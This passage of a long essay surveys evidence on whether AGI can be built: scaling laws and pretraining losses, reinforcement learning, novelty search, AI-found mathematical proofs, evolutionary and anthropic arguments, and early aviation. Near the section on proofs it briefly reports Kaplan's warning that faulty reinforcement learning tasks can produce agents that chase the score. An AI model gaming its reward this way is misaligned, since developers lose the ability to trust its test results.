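which does not depend on compute. With α at 0.35 and B at 2.85 times A, the ratio is about 20. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) adds that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A company with millions of users may prefer a smaller model trained for longer, because it costs less to run.

The published constants were wrong. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the colours on a graph and fitted the formula again. The original fitting program had stopped too early, and rounding had added to the error. With the corrected constants, Chinchilla's predicted loss barely changes, from 1.94 to 1.97, but the floor E rises from 1.69 to 1.82, so the improvement still available below Chinchilla's loss shrinks from about 0.25 to 0.16. Two versions of a formula can therefore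 give nearly the same loss for models already trained while differing by a third in how much further improvement they predict is possible.

Loss also falls slowly along the curve. With the original constants, ten times the parameters and ten times the data, which together require a hundred times the compute, would reduce Chinchilla's loss from 1.94 to 1.81. Nobody can tell from those figures whether the larger model could write a working program, because the loss is an average that gives a predictable comma the same weight as the digit on which a calculation depends. Google DeepMind researchers also warn that a low score does not prove accuracy, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. If most people who write about a subject repeat the same error, a model lowers its loss by predicting that error.

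### OpenAI's record of its own losses

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the company's pretraining losses since GPT-3.5. Pretraining is the stage before reinforcement learning, in which a model learns to predict text. *Perplexity and Intelligence* gives a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. When OpenAI reached a model at about 0.76, it began solving open problems in mathematics one after another. As the loss falls from 0.99 to 0.76, the typical probability given to the correct token rises from 37 to 47 per cent. OpenAI measured these losses on its own code, which is more predictable than ordinary prose, so they are not comparable with Chinchilla's 1.94.

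A modest change in loss accompanied the step from a chatbot to a research mathematician, which is the best evidence for the view that scaling can produce abilities nobody designed. Pachocki writes that it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more to appear between 0.68 and 0.70 but does not know what they will be. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* quotes a stronger comment from Yudkowsky, that "Not one soul upon the Earth" predicted where each ability would fall. Both men were making a point about safety, but the same ignorance limits what anyone can promise about AGI, because a developer can forecast next year's loss fairly well and still have little idea what the model will be able to do.

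METR's *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 OpenAI models. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that. Getting from GPT-4's loss to 0.76 would have taken nearly seven years at the old rate, but takes one at the new rate. Under a scaling law with fixed constants, each further reduction should take more compute than the last, so something besides steady growth in size must have changed.

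The acceleration may have had ordinary causes. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the LessWrong user gw points out that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years. In gw's account, OpenAI then fixed the problem, applied two years of ordinary research at once, and had plenty of unused computing power. OpenAI similarly attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to help from AI. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI admits that its test sample is small. With so few models since February, it is hard to tell a catch-up from a lasting change of pace.

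Better data may matter as much as bigger computers. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) combined training methods and public text collections from different years between 2019 and 2025, then compared the resulting models on ten fairly easy tests. Better data reduced the compute needed for a given result by a factor of 12, while better models reduced it by a factor of 3.7. The experiments were tiny, at most 10^19 FLOP, so the proportions might differ for a leading model. Still, a slogan like "scale is all you need" leaves out the skill involved in choosing and cleaning text.

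### When a lower loss did not mean a better model

From 2023 to late 2025, OpenAI's pretraining loss barely moved. Headlines in late 2024 declared scaling dead, and GPT-4.5, a very large model released in February 2025, seemed to confirm this when it disappointed many users. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* explains that GPT-5 would have needed around 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to continue the trend of earlier GPT models, but it used less than GPT-4.5. Companies were short of chips and had found a more efficient way to turn compute into performance.

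That way was reinforcement learning. Jared Kaplan, now Anthropic's chief science officer, answered Pachocki in December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage at all. He compared losses with scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number. The Chinese technology site IT之家, in *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, reports these figures for OpenAI's models:

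| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4.5 predicted text better than o3 but was much less capable. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain from GPT-4o to o3 to reinforcement learning. Kaplan disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 used less than 10^26 FLOP, under a tenth of what GPT-5 would have needed to stay on the old trend. Anyone who predicted in 2022 that AGI would come simply from repeating the GPT-3 recipe with more chips was therefore wrong about the years that followed.

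Sutton's claim holds up better here, because reinforcement learning is another general method that improves with computation. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024, around the time reasoning models arrived. But Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found no acceleration in one of the four measures it examined, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks on which models get five attempts and no outside tools. Developers had not concentrated their reinforcement learning on tasks of that sort. This fits what Sutskever and others suspect, that models improve most on the kinds of tasks they were trained on.

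### A search that ignores its goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, computer scientists then at the University of Central Florida, made a more radical claim than Sutton's. They argued that when a goal is ambitious, trying to get closer to it can prevent people from reaching it, because the steps that lead there may not look like progress. Their 2011 paper *Abandoning Objectives* demonstrated this with a simulated robot in a maze.

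The maze was deceptive. Some dead ends were separated from the exit only by a wall, while the real route first led away from it. A robot that always moved to reduce its straight-line distance to the exit would get stuck in a dead end.

Lehman and Stanley did not program the robot to drive. They started with a population of small, random neural networks, let each one steer the robot for a fixed time, and recorded where it stopped. Then they scored the networks, copied the better ones with small random changes, and began again. In the ordinary version, the score was higher the closer a robot finished to the exit. In the version they called novelty search, closeness to the exit counted for nothing. They looked up the k earlier or current robots that had stopped nearest to the new one, and calculated

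novelty = (d₁ + d₂ + … + d_k) / k

where each d is the distance between two stopping places. With k set at 15, a robot that hits the same wall as everybody else scores close to zero, and one that stops in an empty corridor scores highly.

At first almost any movement is new. Once many robots have hit the nearest walls, hitting them again scores low, and a network that can get round a corner scores well. Its descendants soon fill the next corridor, and reaching it stops being new too. The population keeps spreading into parts of the maze where no robot has stopped before, and eventually a robot reaches the exit.

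On the hard maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs, rewarding closeness to the exit in 3, and choosing parents at random in 4. On an easier maze, novelty search and rewarding closeness both succeeded in every run, but novelty search took about a third as many trials.

Stanley had seen something similar on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by picking ones they liked and letting a program produce variations. He once picked an image that looked like an alien's face. A few generations later, its eyes had turned into the wheels of a car, though he had not been looking for one. When he and a colleague later gave the program finished Picbreeder images as targets, it usually could not reproduce the more complicated ones. *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned*, his 2015 book with Lehman, extends the lesson to inventions. Vacuum tubes made early electronic computers possible, but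 the people who developed the tubes were working on radio and other electrical equipment. Someone in 1900 who funded only research that looked like computing would have ignored their work.

### How far the maze goes

Novelty search relied heavily on the maze's outer wall. When Lehman and Stanley opened the wall so that robots could wander off indefinitely, novelty search succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, about as badly as the ordinary method with 2. The robots had endless new places to stop, nearly all of them useless. Technology is much more like the open maze. A laboratory can produce any number of new programs that do nothing of interest, so it needs some idea of which differences are worth pursuing. Lehman and Stanley supplied that idea themselves when they chose to compare stopping places, which are what matter in a maze. If they had compared how often each robot turned left, the search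 would probably have failed.

The experiment also handicapped the goal-seeking robots by giving them a bad measure of progress. They would have done well if they had been scored on the distance left to travel along the corridors. Lehman and Stanley could answer that nobody can calculate that distance without a map, and people attempting something unprecedented have no map. This seems right for AGI. In 1990 a researcher could not have said whether better chess programs, a larger database of common-sense facts or a better speech recogniser was closest to AGI in any useful sense.

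A successful novelty search took about 35,000 trials on average, each a short simulation. No company can train 35,000 leading models to see which are interesting. But thousands of research groups, each pursuing its own problem, come closer to that number without central direction. The maze experiment gives some support to having many such groups, but much less to telling any one of them to abandon its goal. Even novelty search needed somebody to notice when a robot had reached the exit.

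### Who foresaw language models

The history of large language models is a good test of this view, since several groups were openly trying to build AGI while other people invented the parts. In 2017 eight researchers at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*, a paper about machine translation. Earlier translation networks read a sentence one word at a time, which made poor use of graphics chips that can do thousands of calculations at once. The Google researchers' design, the transformer, handles all the words together. For each word, the network gives every word in the sentence a share of attention, with the shares adding up to 1, and combines information from the words in those proportions. In "the dog stayed in because it was tired", a trained network can give "dog" a large share when it processes "it". The researchers planned to try the design on images, audio and video, but they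 didn't mention a general assistant.

Speech recognisers had predicted the next word for decades to choose between words that sound alike, but a few people had seen more in the idea. Marcus Hutter, the co-author of the formula for intelligence, set up a prize in 2006 for compressing a sample of Wikipedia, on the grounds that a program would have to understand the text to compress it really well. Compression and prediction are the same problem, because a symbol to which a program gave probability p takes about log₂(1/p) bits to store. A symbol given a probability of 1 in 2 takes one bit, and a symbol given 1 in 1,024 takes ten. Pachocki still describes pretraining as building a compressor. Hutter was right about the objective more than a decade early, although he did not predict which machine would achieve it.

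OpenAI combined the two parts. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character in Amazon reviews, and found that one unit tracked whether a review was favourable, though they hadn't trained it to do that. The next year they trained a transformer to predict words, and called it GPT. It still needed extra training for each task, but GPT-2 could write coherent paragraphs and GPT-3 could do a new task after seeing a few examples in its input. The company then trained GPT-3.5 to follow instructions, using people's ratings of its answers, and released ChatGPT as a research preview, though its own staff were surprised by how many people wanted it.

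Long reasoning arrived in much the same way. In 2022 Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed a large model some worked examples with the steps written out, and its score on school arithmetic problems rose from 18 to 57 per cent. OpenAI found that GPT-4 was good at using such steps, which led it to train models specifically to reason. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek published a recipe that rewarded a pretrained model only for correct final answers in the right format, not for length or self-correction. As training went on, the model still wrote longer reasoning and went back over its mistakes, and its score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6 to 71 per cent.

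Sutton might like this last step best. He wanted machines that "can discover like we can, not which contain what we have discovered". A model trained only to predict human writing fits that description poorly, and one that finds its own way of solving problems by trial and error fits it better, although it still starts from human text.

None of these people had planned the whole route, but most of them could see one step ahead and took it on purpose. OpenAI had wanted to build AGI since 2015 and at first put much of its effort into game-playing agents and a robot hand, which looked like more direct routes. It moved its effort to language when language models started working. The Google researchers who only wanted better translation supplied an essential part, and OpenAI, which had a much more ambitious aim, recognised what the part was good for. Lehman and Stanley's account explains the Google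 researchers' contribution much better than it explains OpenAI's recognition of its use.

Training itself is an even clearer exception. Engineers pursued a single objective, lower loss, for years without reaching a dead end. With billions of parameters to adjust, there nearly always seems to be a way to keep improving. This was an empirical discovery that few people would have predicted in 2010.

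### Proofs that arrived before the understanding

The AI proofs of 2026 make it possible to ask whether a deep problem can be solved before people understand the solution. The Riemann hypothesis is the best case. Bernhard Riemann proposed it in 1859, and it concerns how regularly the prime numbers are spread. A standard formula estimates how many primes there are below any number x. If the hypothesis is true, then for x above about 2,657 the estimate is never wrong by more than

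√x × ln x / 8π

There are 37,607,912,018 primes below a trillion. The hypothesis implies that the estimate is within about 1.1 million of that number, and the actual error is 38,263. Computers had checked trillions of cases of the hypothesis without finding an exception, so most mathematicians already believed it and wanted to know why it was true.

*An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, 2026) reports that on 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The proof was 17 million lines long, which would take more than six months to read at one line a second, day and night. But it was written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, so mathematicians only had to confirm that the opening statement and its definitions correctly expressed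 the hypothesis and that the checking software was sound. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

So people knew the answer was right well before anyone could have followed the whole argument. This contradicts the strong form of Yudkowsky's old view that understanding must come first.

But the search was guided. Alpöge chose and guided the approach, and says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, 2026). Claude had also learned from the published work of generations of mathematicians. Understanding of the proof may follow soon. Five days after the release, a version of 76,000 lines appeared, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. In *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Michael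 Rubinstein (2026) confirmed it by computer, along with a proof of the same statement for a whole family of related functions. A method that works for the whole family is less likely to be a one-off trick.

Other results went against what experts expected. The number of steps needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as some power of n, and many researchers thought the lowest possible power was 2. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4* (Andreas Maier, 2026) describes OpenAI's proof that it is exactly 2.25. In October, OpenAI's AI also proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how hard it is to find even approximate answers to many problems. Scott Aaronson's *The Mathocalypse* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

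Some problems remain unsolved, including P versus NP. AI helped raise the record rank for an elliptic curve, a measure of how many independent solutions its equation has, from at least 29 to at least 32, but with a technique that Noam Elkies introduced in 2006. *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (Quanta Magazine, 2026) reports that nobody yet knows whether the rank has a maximum.

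Many mathematicians are unhappy about how this is happening. In September, before the Riemann proof, 25 Fields Medal winners, including Terence Tao, published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (2026). They accept that AI can now solve major problems, but object that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks, when solving a problem is only a proxy for the understanding mathematicians want. A famous problem is useful partly because people have to invent and learn new ideas to solve it. If a machine solves it first, people still have to learn those ideas, but get less recognition for doing so. Mathematicians also disagree about who deserves the credit. The Leiden Declaration, which thousands of them signed, reserves it for humans, while Anthropic lists Claude as an author (*What does authorship mean in the age of AI?*, Quanta Magazine, 2026).

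The medallists' complaint makes sense only because it is now possible to solve a problem without understanding it, which is good news for someone who merely wants the result. Pachocki thinks research on pretraining could be next, with an avalanche of advances conceivable as soon as 2027. Pretraining research provides the right kind of feedback, because an AI system can propose a change to the training method, try it on a small model and see whether the loss falls, without any theory of why. Such experiments are slower and more expensive than checking a proof, and results on small models do not always carry over to large ones, but overcoming these difficulties does not require anybody to understand intelligence.

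AGI has no equivalent of the Lean checker. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis exactly and then ignore how the machine proved it, but nobody can write down "general intelligence that does what we intended" in a form a computer can verify. Developers therefore have to rely on tests. Kaplan warns that faulty reinforcement learning tasks can directly produce agents that chase the score, and developers who don't understand what they have found may not notice for some time.

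## What human evolution shows about the difficulty

As far as anyone knows, natural selection is the only search process that has ever produced general intelligence, and it did so without a theory or anyone to check the results. Engineers can plan ahead and borrow ideas, so it seems that they should be able to produce it too. The strength of this argument depends on how often evolution produces general intelligence, and Earth is the only planet where anyone has been able to look.

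### Moravec, Chalmers and the natural example

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford, gave an early version of the argument in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1976). He observed that intelligence had arisen separately in vertebrates and molluscs, and described a film in which an octopus finds a lobster in a corked fishbowl and eventually pulls out the cork. He argued that if a device exists in nature, designing something equally good cannot be impossibly difficult for humans, just as birds had shown that flight was possible. He thought AI mainly lacked processing power, because computers were about a million times too slow, a gap he expected could close in ten years. In *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), Moravec still argued that engineers could retrace the evolution of vertebrate brains in small steps, without any great theory.

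*Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), a critique from John McCarthy's files, disputes Moravec's emphasis on computing power. It argues that even a billion times more power might not be enough with the ideas then available, while the computers of the time might reach human-level intelligence if programmed well enough. It adds that evolution apparently spent most of its time on the lower levels of life, perhaps on single cells.

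The philosopher David Chalmers later reduced the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human intelligence mechanically and without miracles. The second is that if evolution can do that, people can probably produce human-level AI before long. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) took "before long" to mean within centuries, because he thought the main bottleneck was finding the right software. He said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, but thought it more likely than not by 2100.

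### What the argument has to assume

Carl Shulman, a researcher at Yudkowsky's institute, and the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom separated two arguments in this reasoning that people tend to confuse (*How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, 2012). Both arguments assume that evolving human intelligence was "non-hard", meaning that a smooth path of small improvements leads to it and most planets with life get there. The alternative they consider is that evolution needs extraordinary luck, so that only one in 10^1000 planets with life succeeds.

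The argument from problem difficulty adds the premise that a problem that was not hard for evolution cannot be extremely difficult for engineers. This premise is a claim about human ingenuity, and Shulman and Bostrom point out that the evidence for it must come from outside evolution. They also note that anyone who expects engineers to solve extremely difficult problems would not need the evolutionary argument.

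The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies less on ingenuity. Engineers would run selection on a computer, as Lehman and Stanley did in their maze. The argument works only if computers will soon be fast enough to repeat all the useful selection that human ancestors went through.

### Why every civilisation finds that intelligence evolved

Both arguments infer from one success that success was not very unlikely. Shulman, in *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, explains the flaw by comparing intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, most planets with observers would lack it, so bats and dolphins are good evidence that it is not so hard. But observers would find that intelligence had evolved on their planet however hard it was to evolve, so our own existence is not similarly good evidence about intelligence.

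Suppose two universes each have a billion planets with life. In one, 900 million of those planets produce a civilisation, and in the other only three do. In both universes, every civilisation that studies its own past will discover that evolution produced it, so its members cannot use that discovery to work out which universe they live in. This is an observation selection effect, a bias that arises because only certain outcomes leave anyone to observe them.

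### Two rules for reasoning about one's own existence

Philosophers disagree about how to correct for this bias. Shulman and Bostrom compare two rules, using a story in which God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, God creates ten people in rooms numbered 1 to 10. If it lands tails, he creates a thousand people in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Someone who knows this setup finds that their room is one of the first ten, and wonders how the coin landed.

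According to the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), people should reason as if somebody had picked them at random from all the observers of their kind who exist. After heads, everyone is in the first ten rooms. After tails, only 1 per cent are. Heads therefore becomes 100 times as likely as tails:

P(heads | first ten rooms) = (½ × 1) / (½ × 1 + ½ × 0.01) = 100/101

Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), a person's existence is also evidence that there are many observers. Before looking at the room number, the person should think tails is 100 times as likely as heads, because tails creates 100 times as many people. The room number then favours heads by the same factor, so the odds end up even.

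The rules give very different answers about evolution. Under SSA, if the observers in question are evolved intelligent beings, the fact that humans evolved is no evidence either way, because all such beings come from planets where intelligence evolved. SIA favours whatever hypothesis produces more observers like us, so it makes easy evolution 10^1000 times as likely as the extraordinary-luck alternative. Shulman and Bostrom calculate that even if all the other evidence favoured extraordinary luck by a trillion trillion to one, a believer in SIA should bet ten billion dollars against a cent that the luck hypothesis is wrong. But SIA does not favour the fastest evolution imaginable, because if intelligence arose quickly almost everywhere, few observers would find themselves on a planet as old as Earth with no sign of other intelligent life.

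Many people find such confidence absurd when it rests on so little evidence. Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026), in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning*, imagine a woman called Alice who has spent her whole life in a jail cell. A rule that, like SIA, rewards crowded universes can make her 99.9 per cent sure that life arises on more than one in a thousand suitable planets, though she has never seen the sky. They propose that Alice should take into account both that she exists and that she is one observer among however many there are. The pull towards crowded universes then cancels out. If N planets could support life and each has probability p of producing observers, the evidence from her existence is proportional to

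1 − (1 − p)^N

which is close to 1 unless p is well below 1/N. With a million suitable planets, Alice has strong evidence only against probabilities far below one in a million.

This formula also limits how much luck a selection effect can hide. The region astronomers can see contains roughly 10^22 stars or more. If nothing lay beyond it, a chance of one in 10^1000 per planet would almost certainly have left the universe empty, so the existence of people would be strong evidence against a chance that small. But a chance of one in a billion billion would be fully compatible with their existence, and so would far smaller chances if the universe is much larger than the visible region. SIA gives the evolutionary argument nearly as much support as possible, but few people would accept the same rule elsewhere. Anyone who rejects SIA has to look at the details of how life developed on Earth.

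### Octopuses and crows

The selection effect guarantees that observers will find intelligence among their own ancestors, but not that they will find clever animals on other branches of the tree of life. People could have evolved in a world where octopuses were no smarter than clams. Clever octopuses are therefore evidence about how easily intelligence evolves, just as animals with sonar are evidence about how easily sonar evolves.

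The last common ancestor of people and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very primitive nervous system. Octopuses have since evolved large brains and good memories, and they use tools. The ancestors of people and crows separated about 300 million years ago, yet a crow named Betty bent a straight wire into a hook, without training, to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose line split from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and seem to have a sense of number. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that evolving brains like these from the simplest nervous systems was probably not exceptionally hard.

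Complex cognition also evolved rarely. *A multi trait embodied framework for the evolution of brains and cognition* compares 35 traits across 17 animal lineages and finds complex brains and cognition in only three: vertebrates, cephalopods (the group that includes octopuses), and arthropods such as insects. All three combined sharp eyesight with fast movement in three dimensions.

The lucky event could also have come earlier, in something all these animals inherited. Eyes have evolved many times, but eyes in every lineage use light-sensitive proteins called opsins and some of the same controlling genes, which the common ancestor already had. Similarly, the first neurons might have had some rare property that made large brains possible later. This worry has weakened since 2012, because engineers have made a lot of progress with artificial neurons, which are far simpler than real ones, without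 copying whatever might have been special about early neurons.

Octopuses and crows also leave open how hard the last step to human intelligence was. None of them does algebra, and their brains may work in a way that does not extend to human abilities. The fact that only humans have taken that step does not necessarily show that it was hard, because the first species to take it may prevent others from doing so. People have driven many large animals to extinction and are the only surviving hominids.

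### Why hard steps look evenly spaced

The timing of evolution provides evidence about that last stretch. In 1983 the physicist Brandon Carter noticed that people had appeared rather late in the period during which Earth can support life. By the figures Shulman and Bostrom use, that period lasts about 5.5 billion years, of which roughly 1.1 billion remain. If intelligence usually took 100 million years to evolve, people should expect to find themselves on a young planet. If it usually took a trillion years, nearly all planets would become uninhabitable before it evolved, and on the few exceptions it would quite possibly evolve late. The usual time could also be close to the lifetime of a star, but Carter saw no reason why the pace of evolution should match that of the nuclear reactions in the Sun. He concluded that intelligence probably takes much longer to evolve than most planets stay habitable.

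Carter attributed the delay to hard steps, which he defined in *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) as essential steps that are "against the odds within the allowed time". In the same paper, he raised his original count of one or two hard steps. The economist Robin Hanson compared such steps to locks.

Suppose many burglars each have one hour to open two locks in order, trying combinations at random. The first lock takes 10 hours on average and the second takes 100. Only about one burglar in 2,000 opens both. The chance of opening the current lock in any given minute is small and nearly constant, so among the burglars who succeed, every possible pair of opening times is about equally likely. Their locks open after about 20 and 40 minutes on average, with 20 minutes left over. If the second lock took 1,000 hours instead, only one burglar in 20,000 would succeed, but the average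 times among the successes would hardly change.

Hard steps therefore tend to be evenly spaced, however much they differ in difficulty, and the time left at the end tends to be about as long as the gaps. If there are n hard steps in a period of length T, the probability of finishing with at least L to spare is

P = (1 − L/T)^n

For Earth, L/T is 1.1/5.5, or 0.2. With three hard steps, 51 per cent of successful planets would finish as early as Earth did. With seven, the figure is 21 per cent, and with 20 it is about 1 per cent. So life on Earth could have passed a few hard steps by luck, but it is unlikely to have passed dozens that way.

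Evolution is unlikely to have passed several hard steps in recent prehistory. Suppose that there were seven hard steps and that human intelligence was the last. The other six would be scattered over about 4.4 billion years, and the chance that any of them fell within the 6 million years since the ancestors of people and chimpanzees separated is under 1 per cent. That still leaves room for one hard step between apes and people. Shulman concluded in his slides that human-level AI might follow chimpanzee-level AI with little warning. Hard steps in the distant past matter much less, because engineers with computers do not have to recreate early developments such as the cell.

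### The challenge to the hard-steps model

All of this assumes that evolution could have taken each step at any time, with the same low chance throughout. *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024) argues that it could not. The paper considers the five steps most often proposed: the origin of life, photosynthesis that releases oxygen, complex cells, animals, and *Homo sapiens*. These are on average 0.84 billion years apart, close to the 0.92 billion that the model predicts for five steps in 5.5 billion years. But Mills and colleagues think the timing depended on changes in Earth's environment. People need air with more than half of today's oxygen to live in a place permanently, and open fires need even more. The atmosphere reliably reached the level people need only about 400 million years ago, when 91 per cent of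 Earth's history had passed. On this account, people arrived late because they could not have lived earlier, and their arrival need not have been unlikely.

Biologists often treat an evolutionary step as improbable because it seems to have happened only once. Mills and colleagues answer that earlier examples may have died out without trace, or that the first species to take the step may have filled the available space and kept others out. Plant cells, for example, capture sunlight with structures descended from bacteria that an ancestor absorbed over a billion years ago. Many biologists thought this had happened only once, until they recognised that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something very similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three such species are known, and if they had died out in the distant past, biologists would probably never have identified them.

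Mills and colleagues propose a test of the hard-steps model, which they do not claim to have refuted. Telescopes should find oxygen-rich atmospheres on many Earth-like planets if they are right, and on few if photosynthesis was a hard step. *The Cosmological Hart-Tipler Conjecture* (2026) reports that their criticism has reduced the impact of "grabby aliens", Hanson's related model of how civilisations spread through space.

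Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution*, defend the idea of hard steps but choose different ones, the genetic code and symbolic language. A code is useless without something to interpret it, and the interpreter may depend on the code. Cells, for example, read their genes with machinery built from instructions in those same genes. Evolution therefore had to get both working together, which is much harder than improving one part at a time. Prokopenko and colleagues call this a conjecture, but if it is correct, one of the hardest steps, symbolic language, came very late in the evolution of modern people.

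These proposals disagree about evolution, but neither suggests a serious obstacle for engineers. If humans could evolve only once there was enough oxygen, their evolution did not take unusual luck, and computers don't need oxygen. If language was the hard step, the developers of language models skipped it by training on text from people who already had language. It would be an obstacle mainly for someone trying to evolve intelligence from scratch, without human data.

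### What it would cost to repeat evolution

Shulman and Bostrom estimated how much computing power such a project would take. They ignored everything before nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, and counted the neurons alive at any one time. There are about 10^19 insects. Giving each one the 100,000 neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous, makes 10^24 neurons, and they multiplied by ten to include all other animals. To replay a billion years in one year, a computer would have to simulate these 10^25 neurons at a billion times their natural speed:

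FLOPS needed = 10^25 neurons × 10^9 × FLOPS per neuron

The computing power needed to simulate a neuron depends on the level of detail. A very simple model needs about 1,000 FLOPS, and a realistic electrical model needs 1.2 million. The most detailed models need up to 10,000 times more, or about 10^10 FLOPS, while models that treat groups of neurons together might need as little as 1 FLOPS per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOPS for the whole project. Their upper figure follows from these numbers, but the lowest requirement per neuron gives a total of 10^34, so their lower figure seems to be a thousand times too low.

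The fastest supercomputer at the time, Japan's K computer, ran at 10^16 FLOPS. Ordinary computers were becoming ten times more powerful every 6.7 years. At that rate, computing power would grow by a factor of 10^15 in a century, only just enough to reach 10^31 FLOPS.

Engineers could avoid much of this work. Natural selection also acted on immune systems, digestion and fur, and it often worked against intelligence, because large brains use a lot of energy and take a long time to mature. The same fatal mutations kept recurring. An engineer could select for reasoning alone and provide tests of steadily increasing difficulty. Shulman and Bostrom thought such shortcuts might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude (factors of ten), but knew of no good way to narrow the range. They left out the computation needed to simulate bodies and surroundings, which could be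 small for an abstract world of puzzles but impossibly large for an exact copy of nature.

The largest computing sites of 2026 are far more powerful than the K computer. OpenAI reportedly trained GPT-6 Astra on more than 100,000 Grace Blackwell systems. One Grace Blackwell unit, with two graphics processors, performs about 5 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision usual in training, so 100,000 units would provide 5 × 10^20 FLOPS. If each "system" was instead a full cabinet of 72 processors, the total would be nearly 2 × 10^22. A reasonable guess for the largest sites is 10^21 to 10^22 FLOPS, though AI chips use less precise arithmetic than the K computer did to reach these speeds. The table shows how many FLOPS the project would need after each possible saving.

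| Saving | From 10^31 | From 10^34 | From 10^44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^26 | 10^29 | 10^39 |
| 10 orders of magnitude | 10^21 | 10^24 | 10^34 |
| 25 orders of magnitude | 10^6 | 10^9 | 10^19 |

If the computation required can be cut by 25 orders of magnitude, one large site could run the simulation even under the most demanding assumptions, but a cut of 5 orders would leave it far beyond any site. Between those figures, the answer depends on how much detail a simulated neuron needs, which nobody knows. The argument from evolutionary algorithms therefore remains unproven, but it looks less hopeless than it did in 2012.

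The estimate is more useful as an upper limit on the computation AGI would need, which is how the biological anchors forecast of when AGI might become affordable uses it. Running 10^31 FLOPS for a year takes about 3 × 10^38 operations, over a trillion times the training compute of most Claude models from 2026. These models are not AGI, and they had human writing to learn from, but they show that engineers can reproduce many of the abilities of an evolved mind with a tiny fraction of the computation needed to repeat its evolution. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* similarly argues that the billions of generations behind the first birds were a poor guide to how long engineers would need to achieve flight.

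### Possible, and perhaps findable

The human brain shows that a physical system can be intelligent. Selection effects do not weaken this conclusion, because one example is enough, however lucky it was. Landgrebe and Smith deny that a digital computer can be intelligent, and the example of the brain does not by itself prove them wrong.

The claim that people can find intelligence by searching has weaker support. The intelligence of octopuses and crows suggests that much of the path to human intelligence was not exceptionally hard, and the timing of human evolution makes a long series of lucky breaks near the end unlikely. Neither rules out one rare step between apes and humans. Fossils are unlikely to settle that, because a species that got past such a step by luck would leave much the same remains as one that got past it easily. Engineers can learn more by seeing whether their own systems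 stop improving before they reach human ability.

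## What flight, nuclear energy and other hard ventures show

People who argue about AGI also cite earlier attempts at things that experts thought very hard or impossible. Optimists often mention aeroplanes and atomic energy, which both arrived soon after eminent people dismissed them. Sceptics mention alchemists, who worked for centuries without making any gold. Either side can easily pick an example that suits it, so the details of each case matter.

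### Langley and the Wright brothers

Birds had always shown that something heavier than air could fly. In the 1890s Samuel Langley, an astronomer who ran the Smithsonian Institution, was the best-placed person in America to build a machine that did. On 6 May 1896 he launched a 25-pound model with a small steam engine over the Potomac River, and it flew about 3,300 feet. The War Department later gave him $50,000 towards a version that could carry a person. Air & Space Magazine's *This Odd Early Flying Machine Made History* explains that Langley simply scaled up his models, and the larger structure could not bear the loads. Making an aircraft four times as large in every dimension multiplies its wing area by 16 but its weight by 64, so each square foot of wing has to carry four times as much. Langley had also given the pilot very little control.

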